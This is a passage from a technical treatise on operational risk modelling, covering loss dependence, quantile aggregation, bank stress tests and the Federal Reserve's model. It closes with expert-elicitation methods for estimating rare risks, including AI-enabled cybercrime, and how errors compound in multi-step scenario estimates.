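Cope and Antonini's *Observed correlations and dependencies among operational losses in the ORX consortium database* was the first large study of dependence between banks' operational losses. It used about 90,000 losses that 41 organisations recorded between 2002 and 2007, totalled by quarter. Its main measure was Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of quarters in which two risks moved in the same direction minus the share in which they moved in opposite directions. With few exceptions the correlation was no higher than 20%, which means that the two risks moved together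 in at most 60% of the pairs. Cope and Antonini found only slight evidence that extreme losses occur together, and they could not accurately estimate the diversification benefit at the 99.9% level from these data.

Abdymomunov and Ergen (2017), in *Tail Dependence and Systemic Risk in Operational Losses*, reached a different result with supervisory data on more than 277,000 losses at 31 US bank holding companies from 2004 to 2014. Ordinary correlations were again mostly below 10%, but with a t copula the median correlation between the main types of loss was around 30%, and at some banks it was above 50%. Tail losses at different large banks had an average correlation of 42%. The LIBOR fines and other industry-wide scandals of those years may have raised the figures, whereas Cope and Antonini's data end before the worst of the financial crisis.

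Pairs of risks with the same low correlation in ordinary years can behave very differently in extreme years. The table compares two copulas that both have a Kendall correlation of 20%. It shows how often two risks both exceed their own 1-in-5-year, 1-in-20-year or 1-in-1,000-year loss in the same year.

| | Both above 1-in-5 | Both above 1-in-20 | Both above 1-in-1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 25 years | 1 in 400 years | 1 in 1 million years |
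| Gaussian copula | 1 in 15 years | 1 in 137 years | 1 in 63,000 years |
| Gumbel copula | 1 in 13 years | 1 in 69 years | 1 in 3,900 years |

The two copulas give nearly the same chance of simultaneous losses at the 1-in-5 level, but their estimates differ by a factor of 16 at the 1-in-1,000 level. Ten years of quarterly totals would contain, on average, 0.3 quarters with both risks above their 1-in-20 level under the Gaussian copula and 0.6 under the Gumbel, so one bank's records are not enough to determine which copula is right.

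Most recorded losses are also small, and small losses may have different causes from large ones, so the records can understate or overstate the link between large losses. In an example from Kelliher and colleagues, manual processing errors and card fraud are unrelated from day to day, but a badly installed system can cause both mass processing errors and a large cyber theft. Conversely, careless recruitment may link petty theft with clerical mistakes, while rogue trading and large system failures are largely unrelated.

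The measured correlation between rare events is low even when the underlying dependence is strong. Kelliher and colleagues simulated five risks, each with a 10% chance of a loss, using a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 50%. The correlation between the numbers of losses was only about 25%. The 9% in the faulty update example arises in the same way.

Operational losses also depend on the economy, so a record from a few prosperous years is poor evidence about how losses combine in a recession. *U.S. Banking Sector Operational Losses and the Macroeconomic Environment* (Abdymomunov, Curti and Mihov, 2020) found that large US banks have higher operational losses in bad economic conditions, largely because extreme losses become more frequent and more severe. *Operational Risk Is More Systemic than You Think* (Berger, 2021) reports that such losses also occur at several banks at the same time,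 and that tail events drive this effect.

Delays partly offset this effect. A bank that sells unsuitable products during a boom may lose money on loans in the following recession and pay the fines years later. These losses fall in different years, so a one-year model should link them less closely than their shared cause suggests.

### Why the sum of the quantiles is not a ceiling

Adding the separate 99.9% quantiles avoids having to measure dependence, but the result is not always cautious. Shevchenko and Peters explain that this amounts to assuming perfect positive dependence between the risks, and warn that the true figure can be higher. Suppose each of two risks has a 0.08% chance a year of costing EUR 1 billion and otherwise costs nothing. The 99.9% quantile of each is zero, because the chance of any loss is below 0.1%, so their sum is also zero. But if the risks are independent, the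 chance of at least one loss is 0.16%, and the 99.9% quantile of the total is EUR 1 billion.

Paul Embrechts and colleagues give a more realistic case in *An Academic Response to Basel 3.5* (2014), using eight risks with the same Pareto distribution, which has an exponent of 2. This tail is milder than many estimates for bank losses. Each risk has a 99.9% quantile of 30.6, in arbitrary units, so the eight quantiles add up to 245. Depending on how the risks are linked, the 99.9% quantile of the total can be as low as 31 or as high as 465. With 56 risks, the number of cells in the Basel II grid of business lines and event types, the individual quantiles add up to 1,715 and the quantile of the total can be as high as 3,454.

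The 99.9% quantile of the total loss can be higher than it is under perfect dependence. When the risks move together perfectly, the worst 0.1% of years cost 498 on average but range from 245 to enormous sums, and the quantile is the bottom of that range. The arrangement that gives a quantile of 465 spreads the largest losses over different years, so that one risk has a gigantic loss while the others have only large ones. Nearly all of these years then cost about the same, so the bottom of the range rises close to the average.

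The expected shortfall is the average loss in the years beyond the quantile. The sum of the separate shortfalls, here 498, is an upper limit for the quantile of the total under any form of dependence. The paper does not settle which realistic kinds of dependence push that quantile above 245, the sum of the separate quantiles. It warns that banks often treated this smaller sum as an upper limit and then deducted 10% to 30% for diversification, which in this example would leave 170 to 220.

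With even heavier tails, the sum can be too low without any unusual dependence. Consider $n$ independent risks with the same Pareto distribution and exponent $\alpha$. With $n$ risks an enormous loss is $n$ times as likely, so by the single-loss approximation the quantile of the total is about $n^{1/\alpha}$ times that of a single risk. The sum of the quantiles is $n$ times that of a single risk. Hence

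$$\frac{\text{quantile of the total}}{\text{sum of the quantiles}} \approx n^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

For six risks this ratio is 0.41 if $\alpha = 2$ and 0.78 if $\alpha = 1.16$, the exponent fitted earlier to the PRA's example. It is 1.57 if $\alpha = 0.8$, so adding the quantiles would then understate the risk by more than a third.

Chen (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, showed that for independent Pareto losses with an infinite mean, the quantile of the total exceeds the sum of the quantiles at every probability level, not only in the far tail. Chen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Value-at-Risk superadditivity*, extended this result to Pareto losses with different exponents, as long as none is above 1. They also showed that it cannot hold at every level when all the means are finite.

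*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* tested the idea on the six business lines that had infinite-mean tails in the analysis of 2002 bank data. Assuming the lines were independent, it found that the quantile of the total loss exceeded the sum of the lines' quantiles at every level it plotted from 95% to 99%, and that the gap widened with the level. With the same parameters, the single-loss approximation puts the 99.9% quantile of the total about 40% above the sum. Chen and Wang cite work showing that, for certain copulas, stronger dependence between infinite-mean losses makes the tail of the total smaller.

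A bank whose scenarios have exponents well above 1 and no important common causes can still use the sum as a cautious figure. If several exponents are near or below 1, the bank should simulate the total and compare it with the sum before calling either prudent.

### Claiming a diversification benefit

The diversification benefit is the amount by which the capital for all risks together falls below the sum of the capital for each risk. Brechmann and colleagues (2013) fitted flexible copulas to real loss data and obtained capital up to 38% below the standard Basel sum. In a 2016 survey of insurers that Kelliher and colleagues cite, the benefit ranged from 16% to 85%. Differences in the insurers' business alone are unlikely to explain such a range.

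The diversification benefit depends heavily on the shape and relative size of the losses, as well as on the correlations. Kelliher and colleagues simulated seven risks with a correlation of 25% between every pair, each with a 25% chance of a loss. The typical loss was GBP 2 million, and one loss in ten was larger than GBP 8 million. At the 99.5% level the benefit was 52%. Raising the 90th percentile from GBP 8 million to GBP 16 million, which makes the tail heavier, lowered the benefit to 44%. In another test, they kept the total of typical losses the same but divided it among the seven risks in the proportions that banks report, where misconduct towards clients dominates. This lowered the benefit from 52% to 31%.

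The Prudential Regulation Authority lets a large firm claim a diversification benefit only if it has evidence of low correlation between losses, and systems for measuring dependence that are sound and "implemented with integrity". The firm must also consider the uncertainty in its estimates, particularly in periods of stress, and validate its assumptions with both quantitative and qualitative techniques. These conditions closely follow Basel II, which required banks to add up their separate risk figures unless they could satisfy their supervisor on the same points.

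All firms should explain how they considered their scenarios in aggregate, how they allowed for dependencies, and why the resulting capital is appropriate. Smaller firms that use a simplified method still have to justify it and keep the result prudent.

Evidence of low correlation is a weak safeguard. In the example with ten scenarios, a bank would measure a correlation of about 9% and might conclude that its risks were nearly independent. It would then claim a benefit of 60% instead of the correct 20%. The requirement to consider stress is more useful, and a bank can meet it by recalculating the total with a common cause added, such as the failure of its most widely used supplier. If the capital figure doubles, the bank should either hold the higher amount or explain why no single failure could trigger so many of its scenarios.

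## Using scenarios in stress tests

A stress test assumes that a stated combination of losses has happened and follows the bank's finances over the next few years. It deals with whether the bank would survive, which the bank cannot learn just from knowing how often several severe losses fall in the same year. If a bank's 1-in-1,000-year total is EUR 600 million and it holds that much capital against operational risk, it still does not know whether the losses would come while borrowers were defaulting, whether depositors would leave, or what it could do in time.

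The Prudential Regulation Authority gives stress tests three purposes. They measure how much capital a bad event would absorb, they check risk models (especially where several risks together could cause larger losses than the sum of their separate losses), and they show how capital needs would change if the business plan went wrong. The Authority expects firms to run stress tests at least once a year and to involve the board in designing the scenarios.

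The calculation doesn't require probabilities, but choosing the losses does, because any bank fails if the losses are large enough. The supervisor asks for scenarios that are "plausible yet severe", including a downturn calibrated to the worst movements in a long historical record. No such record exists for operational losses, so banks have to use the workshop frequencies to decide which combinations deserve attention.

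### Three losses in a recession year

The invented bank with two data centres has EUR 2.6 billion of capital and EUR 20 billion of risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and other assets counted in proportion to their risk. Its capital ratio is therefore 13%, and its supervisor requires at least 7%.

The risk department looks for losses that a recession makes more likely or that lead to one another. Because it is short of income, the bank postpones replacing its cooling plant, and in July the severe version of the data-centre failure costs it EUR 200 million. During the ten days without reliable access, criminals phone customers, pose as bank staff and steal EUR 60 million, which the bank refunds. Small firms that can no longer repay their loans sue over the fees, and the bank has to pay back EUR 250 million. The three losses add up to EUR 510 million.

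This combination is much more likely if a recession raises the chances of the other two events. If a severe recession comes once in 15 years, the severe outage once in 250 and the court ruling once in 20, and the three are independent, they coincide once in 75,000 years, which a committee might dismiss as too remote. If a recession raises the chance of the outage to 1 in 50 and of the ruling to 1 in 4, they coincide once in 3,000 years. A bank with 20 scenarios can also form 1,140 different sets of three, and many of the others may be just as damaging.

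Next, the finance and treasury departments trace the knock-on effects. After the outage, customers withdraw EUR 2 billion of deposits. For two years the bank replaces them with market borrowing that costs 2.5 percentage points more, or EUR 50 million a year. The bank also loses EUR 40 million in profit because new customers go elsewhere. The original cost table left out this lost profit, but a test of survival has to include it. Because the complaints team is busy with a million outage claims, the bank pays an outside firm EUR 25 million to handle the fee refunds. These effects add EUR 165 million, about a third of the original losses.

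The finance department already has a projection for the recession alone, after planned dividends. The table adds the other costs, in millions of euros and ignoring tax.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result in the recession | | −400 | −150 | +100 |
| Three operational losses | | −510 | 0 | 0 |
| Knock-on costs | | −50 | −80 | −35 |
| Capital at the end of the year | 2,600 | 1,640 | 1,410 | 1,475 |
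| Risk-weighted assets | 20,000 | 21,000 | 21,500 | 21,000 |
| **Capital ratio** | 13.0% | 7.8% | 6.6% | 7.0% |
| Ratio in the recession alone | 13.0% | 10.5% | 9.5% | 10.2% |

The bank gets through the recession comfortably without the three losses, but with them it is EUR 95 million short of its capital requirement at the end of the second year. Several common shortcuts would have hidden the shortfall. A one-year test would have ended with a capital ratio of 7.8%. Without the knock-on costs, the lowest ratio would have been 7.2%. If the department had assumed constant risk-weighted assets, although loans become riskier in a recession, the bank would have passed by EUR 10 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority wants firms to project both their capital and their requirement over three to five years, and to allow for second-order effects.

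It also lets a firm count only the resources it could reasonably rely on in the scenario. The bank has insurance against equipment failure, but the insurer may dispute the claim for years because of the muted alarm, so the table leaves out any payment.

The bank considers its possible responses only at this point. Cancelling the second year's dividend saves EUR 60 million. Selling loans with risk-weighted assets of EUR 1 billion, at a loss of EUR 20 million, lowers the requirement by EUR 70 million. Neither measure is enough by itself, but together they raise the ratio to 7.1%, which is EUR 15 million above the requirement. The uncertainty in the compensation cost alone is larger than that margin.

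Firms should report the results before and after actions such as selling loans or cancelling a dividend, and include an action only if they could and would take it in the scenario. Their ability and willingness to do so are both doubtful. In a recession, other banks may be selling loans too, and a bank that cancels its dividend months after a ten-day outage may frighten the investors it needs.

In this example, a working switchover is worth EUR 386 million, compared with EUR 110 million for the dividend and the loan sale together. If the second site had taken over as planned, the outage would have cost about EUR 4 million, the criminals would have had no opportunity, and there would have been no knock-on costs. Capital at the end of the second year would be EUR 1,796 million, a ratio of 8.4%.

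### Starting from failure

Reverse stress testing starts with a bank's failure and works backward to find what could cause it. The Prudential Regulation Authority requires the firms covered by its rule to test their business plans to failure, which it defines as the point where the market loses confidence in the firm and it can no longer carry on its business. Trading partners might refuse to deal with it, for example, or shareholders might refuse to supply new capital. A firm can reach this point well before its money runs out.

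Suppose the treasurer thinks that other banks would stop lending to the invented bank at a capital ratio of 6%, or EUR 1,290 million of capital in the second year. The recession alone leaves it with EUR 2,050 million, so operational losses and knock-on costs of EUR 760 million would cause it to fail. The three losses and their effects total EUR 640 million by then, which is EUR 120 million short of that amount. The group reviews the cost items and finds that the court ruling could make up the difference. The EUR 250 million estimate assumed refunds for the past four years. If the court ordered refunds for six years, and fees had been steady, the refunds would be EUR 375 million and the bank would fail. The bank didn't need to know how far back such claims can reach when it estimated a typical cost, but it can now ask a lawyer.

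The bank could also fail without a large loss. If employers moved their payroll accounts after four days without payments, and other depositors followed, the bank might fail during the outage with a capital ratio above 10%. To identify this possibility, the group has to estimate how many days customers would wait before moving their accounts, which is not in the cost table.

The weakness of the method is that a bank can fail in countless ways, so a group that wants reassurance can choose an absurd one, such as a meteorite strike. The facilitator should therefore ask for the most likely way the bank could fail. The experts still have to estimate frequency, which is difficult, but only for events that matter to the bank's survival. The supervisor expects firms to consider the results when they choose scenarios for their ordinary stress tests.

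### How the Federal Reserve adds operational losses to a recession

The best-known stress test in banking is the US Federal Reserve's annual test. In June the Federal Reserve (2026) published the results for 32 large banks in a hypothetical recession, in which unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by 30% and share prices by 58%. The banks would lose nearly USD 708 billion. Their combined ratio of common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, would fall from 12.8% to 11.2% before recovering, still above the minimum of 4.5%.

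Regulators normally use stress test results directly to set banks' capital requirements. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains that a bank's stress capital buffer is the fall in its capital ratio from the start of the test to the lowest point, plus four quarters of planned dividends.

The recession scenario contains no outages or frauds, so the Federal Reserve estimates operational losses with a statistical model and adds them to the other losses. Its *Supervisory Stress Test Model Documentation* (October 2025) describes the version it proposed. The model treats the largest 1% of past losses, measured relative to the assets of the bank that suffered them, as the tail. For each bank and each of the seven event types, it runs the usual simulation of frequency and severity 250,000 times, drawing the number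 of tail losses over the test's nine quarters from a Poisson distribution. It draws the severities from the pool of all banks' past tail losses, rather than from a fitted curve, and multiplies each by the bank's current assets.

The expected number of tail losses is an average of the bank's own record and the industry's:

$$\lambda_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(\lambda_j^{\text{own}} + \frac{\ln A_j}{\sum_k \ln A_k}\sum_k \lambda_k^{\text{own}}\right)$$

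Here $\lambda_j^{\text{own}}$ is the number of tail losses per quarter in bank $j$'s record, multiplied by nine, and $A_j$ is its assets. Suppose that these figures add up to 45 across 30 banks, so a bank of typical size has an industry figure of 1.5. If this bank has had two tail losses in 60 quarters, its own figure is 0.3 and the average is 0.9. With no tail losses, the average would be 0.75. The industry's experience always has a weight of one half, whether the bank has six years of data or twenty, whereas in the Poisson-gamma model the bank's own record would gain weight as the record got longer.

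The logarithms nearly remove the differences in size between banks. A bank with USD 3 trillion of assets gets a share of the industry total only 10% larger than a bank with USD 200 billion. The difference is 22% if the formula measures assets in millions of dollars instead of single dollars, because a ratio of logarithms depends on the unit. Severities are proportional to assets, so a bank with 15 times the assets suffers losses 15 times as large.

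The model estimates smaller losses more simply, by multiplying their average number by their average size, and adds an allowance for losses below USD 20,000. That allowance made up about 2% of the projected total in 2024.

### Why the 93rd percentile

The Federal Reserve takes the 93rd percentile of the 250,000 totals because four of the nine recessions between 1956 and 2015 were severe. Four severe recessions in 60 years is one every 15 years on average, and $1 - 4/60 \approx 0.93$.

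Choosing the 93rd percentile because a severe recession has a 1 in 15 chance of occurring each year mixes two periods, since the simulated totals cover nine quarters. A nine-quarter total above that percentile occurs about once in 32 years, so the figure is harsher than the reasoning behind it implies. The frequency of recessions also does not show how large operational losses are when one occurs. The percentile is best understood as a convention, with the advantage that anyone can check where it came from.

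Such a percentile can also miss rare events entirely. If a bank averages fewer than 0.073 tail losses of some type in nine quarters, or about one in 31 years, more than 93% of the simulated periods contain none, so the estimated tail loss for that type is zero.

The timing of the loss also matters because the buffer depends on the lowest point of the capital ratio. The model spreads the projected loss evenly over the nine quarters. In the 2026 test, the banks' combined ratio reached its lowest point in the fourth quarter, when an evenly spread loss would have reduced capital by only four ninths of its full amount. The invented bank, by contrast, loses the whole EUR 510 million in the first year.

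### The regression and the fitted curves

Until 2025 the operational loss was mainly an average of two figures, one from this simulation and one from a regression on the economy. The regression related the industry's quarterly losses, divided by its assets, to a single index built from unemployment, corporate bond spreads, stock market volatility and house prices. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed dropping the regression.

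It gave three reasons. The link between the economy and operational losses was strong after 2008 but weaker in the other downturns in the data. Many legal losses from the crisis took years to reach the accounts, and the estimated link weakened unless the modellers assumed that each loss fell due immediately. The result also depended on a few very large losses, since regression methods that limit the influence of outliers gave a considerably weaker link.

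The objections are sound, but dropping the regression leaves a simulation that takes no account of the economic scenario, so a mild recession and a catastrophic one produce the same operational loss. The Federal Reserve accepts that operational losses are linked to the economy, as Abdymomunov, Curti and Mihov found, but doubts that this regression measures the link reliably.

The Federal Reserve also considered replacing the pool of past losses with a fitted lognormal or Pareto curve. These curves have no upper limit, so they could produce losses larger than any on record. But when it fitted them, a few new tail losses changed the parameters so much that projections swung from one year to the next. The AMA had the same instability, and a supervisor that uses the projections to set capital requirements has good reason to avoid it.

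Another proposed change reflects the same preference for stability. The model measures a bank's exposure by its total assets, which rose sharply in the pandemic because banks were holding more cash. The Federal Reserve therefore proposed subtracting cash, US Treasury securities and government agency debt. The adjusted measure explained past operational losses no better than total assets did, but it would have made recent projections steadier.

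### What happened to the proposal

None of this changed the 2026 test. In February the Federal Reserve decided to keep using the 2025 models while it reviewed public comments, with exceptions for certain loans, the default of a trading partner, credit cards and staff pay. The regression therefore remained part of the operational loss calculation. The Federal Reserve also froze the stress capital buffers until 2027, so the 2026 results did not alter any bank's requirement.

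The Federal Reserve adopted its stress test reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will ask for public comment on scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years. According to 鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, the averaging starts in 2028, the final rules largely follow the 2025 proposals, and the Federal Reserve expects them to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements.

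The Federal Reserve (2026) is also finalising the models for the 2027 test and proposing some further changes. Its notice does not mention the operational risk model, but the Federal Reserve has probably dropped the regression, since the rules stayed close to the proposals.

### Comparable figures or new events

The Federal Reserve applies the same model to every bank, so differences between banks' results come from their data rather than their assumptions. A bank can dispute the method, but it cannot lower its figure through workshop estimates or by choosing a milder method.

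The drawback is that the model can only recombine past losses. A simulated total may exceed anything the bank has suffered, because it can include several losses that originally hit other banks. But no single loss can be larger, relative to assets, than the largest in the pool. If the worst loss of some type was 0.5% of a bank's assets, the model will never draw a loss of that type above USD 2 billion for a bank with USD 400 billion in assets.

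The pool also reflects one period of history. Misconduct towards clients and in the market accounted for 72.5% of the amounts lost between 2000 and 2022 by the banks in the 2024 test, much of it after the 2008 crisis. System failures accounted for 1.3%. A ten-day loss of both data centres is unlikely to appear in the simulation unless something similar has already happened to a large bank. This matters less at the 93rd percentile than it would at the 99.9th, because more than twenty years of records from dozens of banks contain many moderately rare losses.

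The model also leaves out much of what a bank does. The Federal Reserve tested an alternative that measured activity in each business line, so that it would not assign a trading house's risks to a credit card company. The Federal Reserve found the results more intuitive but rejected the alternative, mainly because revenue changes with interest rates and other factors that have little to do with operational risk.

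A bank's own scenarios can fill these gaps. They can include an event that no bank has suffered, reflect the bank's actual systems and suppliers, and show what to change. The Federal Reserve says its model is not meant to capture one firm's particular exposures, and it encourages banks to identify their own risks and project the losses.

Outsiders cannot easily tell a careful scenario from a convenient one. The largest US banks must run their own stress tests on the Federal Reserve's recession scenario. All 20 that published results in 2026 projected smaller loan losses than the Federal Reserve did, according to *US banks more optimistic than Fed on loan losses*. That is not chance, but the comparison cannot show whether the banks were too hopeful or the Federal Reserve too cautious, even though there are decades of data on loans and both sides used the same recession. If each bank also chose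 its own operational disasters, a low total might reflect good controls, mild events or workshop participants who wanted a low figure.

A common scenario is a workable compromise. The Bank of England publishes one that several large banks run at the same time, and the Prudential Regulation Authority publishes another as a benchmark for other banks, partly because common scenarios make results easier to compare. Supervisors could add an operational event to the recession in these scenarios, such as a ten-day payments outage, and let each bank estimate the cost from its own customers and systems. If one bank then assumed it would compensate 5% of its customers and a similar bank assumed 25%, the supervisor could ask why their estimates differed. A fixed event would still miss risks specific to one bank, so it could only supplement the bank's own scenarios.

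Michael Barr, the only governor to vote against the reforms, warned that they would weaken the test. Other critics object to linking the test to capital at all. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, considers the exercise increasingly hollow and wants supervisors to stop using it to set capital. Appel would have them use stress tests flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Scenarios suit that purpose better than they suit a formula for setting capital, because managers have a reason to leave out the six-year court ruling when their capital depends on the answer, and much less reason when they only have to explain how the bank might fail.

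## Applying the method where there are almost no loss records

A bank estimating its worst outage at least has records of smaller ones. A government planning for a pandemic has a handful of past cases from very different times, and researchers studying catastrophic misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) have none. With so little data, Bayesian updating leaves the experts' prior almost unchanged, so the quality of the estimate depends on how the experts form their judgements.

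### The UK's register of worst cases

The British government keeps an internal National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it for businesses, charities and local planners. The latest public version, the *National Risk Register 2026*, appeared on 14 July 2026 and covers 95 risks, from floods to attacks on satellites.

For each risk, the responsible department writes a reasonable worst-case scenario. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Under older guidance to departments, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) made public, the scenario should be a "challenging yet plausible" event supported by evidence such as intelligence reports, datasets or historical precedent. Using the same kind of scenario for every risk is meant to keep officials from comparing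 the best case of one with the worst case of another.

The department then estimates the chance of this scenario happening within five years, or within two years if somebody would have to cause it deliberately. Officials convert this percentage into a score from 1 to 5, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which accompanied the 2023 edition. The last two columns of the table convert the 2026 scale into average intervals between events.

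| Score | Chance within the period | Accidents and natural hazards (five years) | Deliberate attacks (two years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Rarer than 1 in 2,500 years | Rarer than 1 in 1,000 years |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200 |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | 1 in 500 to 1 in 97 | 1 in 200 to 1 in 39 |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | 1 in 97 to 1 in 17 | 1 in 39 to 1 in 7 |
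| 5 | Above 25% | More often than 1 in 17 | More often than 1 in 7 |

Officials also score impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). They consider seven kinds of harm, including deaths and injuries, economic cost and the loss of essential services, and base the score on the most severe ones. Panels from industry, local government, charities and universities challenge the results.

One entry concerns a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, or "disease X". The scenario assumes that half the population falls ill and that health and social care face much higher demand for several years. It scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, and that likelihood score corresponds to once in 17 to 97 years. An attack that scores 4 for likelihood sits in the same row of the published matrix but is two and a half times as frequent, because its likelihood is assessed over a shorter period.

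The register gives each scenario one point on the severity curve, as many banks did in 2008. One point is enough to decide which emergencies to prepare for, but it gives no information about a pandemic twice as bad as the one described, because the definition excludes the extremes before anyone scores them.

Covid-19 exposed the danger of relying on one scenario. The 2017 edition had estimated up to 100 deaths from a new infectious disease, and between 20,000 and 750,000 from pandemic influenza. Covid-19 was a new infectious disease, but it killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, a toll within the range estimated for influenza. In its first report, in July 2024, the public inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It recommended a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk, instead of a single reasonable worst case, and more analysis of how risks combine.

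In its response, the UK Government (2025) said it had already reformed the assessment extensively but needed to go further. Officials can now revise a risk whenever the evidence changes, according to the BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025), a summary by a business continuity professional body. The pandemic entry no longer names a disease, and according to the 2026 guide, the share of people who fall ill could be higher or lower than half. Departments must also show how slow-moving problems such as climate change could make sudden emergencies worse. But the pandemic entry still has only one reasonable worst case, so the government has followed the inquiry's main recommendation only in part.

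### Breaking an AI risk into steps

The government classes AI as one of these slow-moving, or chronic, risks. It keeps a separate register of AI risks that includes scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers outside government have tried to quantify some AI risks, mostly in cybercrime, where there is at least some evidence about attacks that don't use AI.

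SaferAI, a research organisation, led the first of these attempts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) covers one step of one scenario. Criminals have already deceived someone at a large company with a targeted email, and now have to create and deploy working malware. Professional forecasters had put the criminals' chance of success at 25% without AI. The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five exercises of increasing difficulty from Cybench, a test of AI systems' hacking skills. For each exercise, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success with an AI system that could solve that exercise but nothing harder.

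Of 20 experts invited, seven answered every question, and the researchers dropped two who had misunderstood it. The remaining five had worked in two separate groups. These are their answers for the fourth exercise:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |

Group A thought that many criminal groups lack technical skill, so an AI system that could solve the exercises would help them a great deal. Group B thought the exercises were isolated puzzles, unlike the messy work of a real attack. Discussion narrowed the range within each group but left the two groups 25 percentage points apart. An organiser who had held only one session would have seen close agreement and had no reason to doubt it.

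A larger study followed in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The expected annual harm in each is

$$\text{attackers} \times \text{attacks per attacker per year} \times \Pr[\text{success}] \times \text{damage per success}$$

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of success at each step. The researchers took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They first estimated every factor for a world without useful AI, using incident data and expert review, then asked how each would change if attackers had AI systems of a given ability.

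Of the 43 experts approached, nine took part. Each made 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, and gave a lowest and highest plausible value and a reason for every estimate. The experts followed the IDEA protocol, with an online discussion. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more about quantities when the AI system was more capable. Some experts whose answers were far from the group's average gave wide ranges, as one would hope, but others did not. One gave a figure that was a third of the estimate for a world without AI, apparently having overlooked that estimate.

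In each run, the simulation draws all the factors from the same expert, which preserves the effect of an expert who is pessimistic about every step. If it picked a different expert for each factor, high and low answers would partly cancel out and the total would look more certain than it is.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They assume that attackers can get past an AI system's safeguards and that defenders do not adapt. They also ask experts for average damage, which people estimate badly when a few disasters account for most of the average, and they do not model the extreme cases separately. The method does not work for a kind of attack that does not yet exist, because it multiplies a baseline number of attackers, which in that case is zero. The study's "state of the art" dates from October 2025. AI systems have improved greatly since, so its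 estimates for a system that can solve the hardest exercises are now more relevant.

### How errors multiply

Suppose experts at the invented bank from earlier sections multiply such estimates to find the probability that criminals will steal EUR 50 million by using AI to imitate the finance director's voice. The bank has never suffered such a theft. It requires five steps, and the experts estimate the probability of each step assuming that the earlier ones have succeeded.

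| Step | Experts' estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals attempt it this year | 60% | 90% |
| A payments clerk believes the caller | 40% | 60% |
| The second approver is also deceived | 30% | 45% |
| The payment passes the bank's automatic limits | 20% | 30% |
| The money is gone before the bank can recall it | 50% | 75% |
| **All five** | **0.72%** | **5.5%** |

Each of the five estimates is too low by a factor of 1.5, an error few people would notice in a workshop, so their product is too low by a factor of $1.5^5 \approx 7.6$. The experts expect the theft once in 139 years, but it should happen about once in 18 years. With ten steps, the factor would be 58.

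If the errors were independent, the typical error in the product would be only a factor of about $1.5^{\sqrt5} \approx 2.5$. The argument for breaking a scenario into steps is that each question is easier, different specialists can answer the parts they know, and unrelated errors partly cancel. But the same people usually answer all the questions after reading the same evidence, so their errors may be correlated. With a correlation of 50%, the typical error rises to a factor of 4.8. In SaferAI's pilot, Group A's average for the fourth exercise was 1.8 times Group B's. If the groups had differed that much on each of five steps, their totals would have differed by a factor of 17.

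The steps can also be related. Suppose half of all criminal groups are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the others succeed 30% of the time. The average is 60% for each step, and multiplying five such steps gives 7.8%. The true average chance of completing all five is 30%, because the skilled groups do so 59% of the time and the others almost never do. Nearly all the groups that reach the fifth step are skilled, so the right estimate for that step is 89%. An expert who is thinking of a typical group will say 60%, even if the form asks them to assume that the earlier steps succeeded.

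*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports from a workshop of 22 experts that most current models of AI risk assume their factors are independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at one part of an attack is probably good at the others. Modelling the links between factors takes a lot of work, since five factors have ten pairs and ten factors have 45, and some links need new guesses that add more uncertainty than they remove. The paper therefore favours models with few factors.

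Missing paths lower the result further. A single chain assumes that the criminals give up if a step fails, but they may try again. Three independent attempts at the 20% step give a 49% chance of passing it, which raises the total from 0.72% to 1.8%. They could also bribe the second approver or take over the finance director's email account. Each of these routes adds to the true risk but is left out of the calculation. Participants in Jackson's workshop suggested that many current methods therefore give something close to a lower bound. Such a figure can help to find the step where a new control would do most good, but it is a poor basis for declaring a risk acceptable.

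Splitting a risk can raise or lower the estimate. When people divide it into alternative causes and add up their estimates, the total tends to be higher, as in Tversky and Koehler's experiment on causes of death. When they divide it into successive steps, they multiply their estimates, and the product is too small if they leave out other routes to the event. A facilitator can check the product by asking a second group to estimate the frequency of the whole event without seeing the steps. If the group estimates once in 20 years and the product is once in 139 years, somebody has to find out which step or route accounts for the gap.

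Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models with different structures. Even if two models give very different estimates of the annual damage, both may show that the same one of three countermeasures would reduce it most, which is enough for many decisions.

### Language models as estimators

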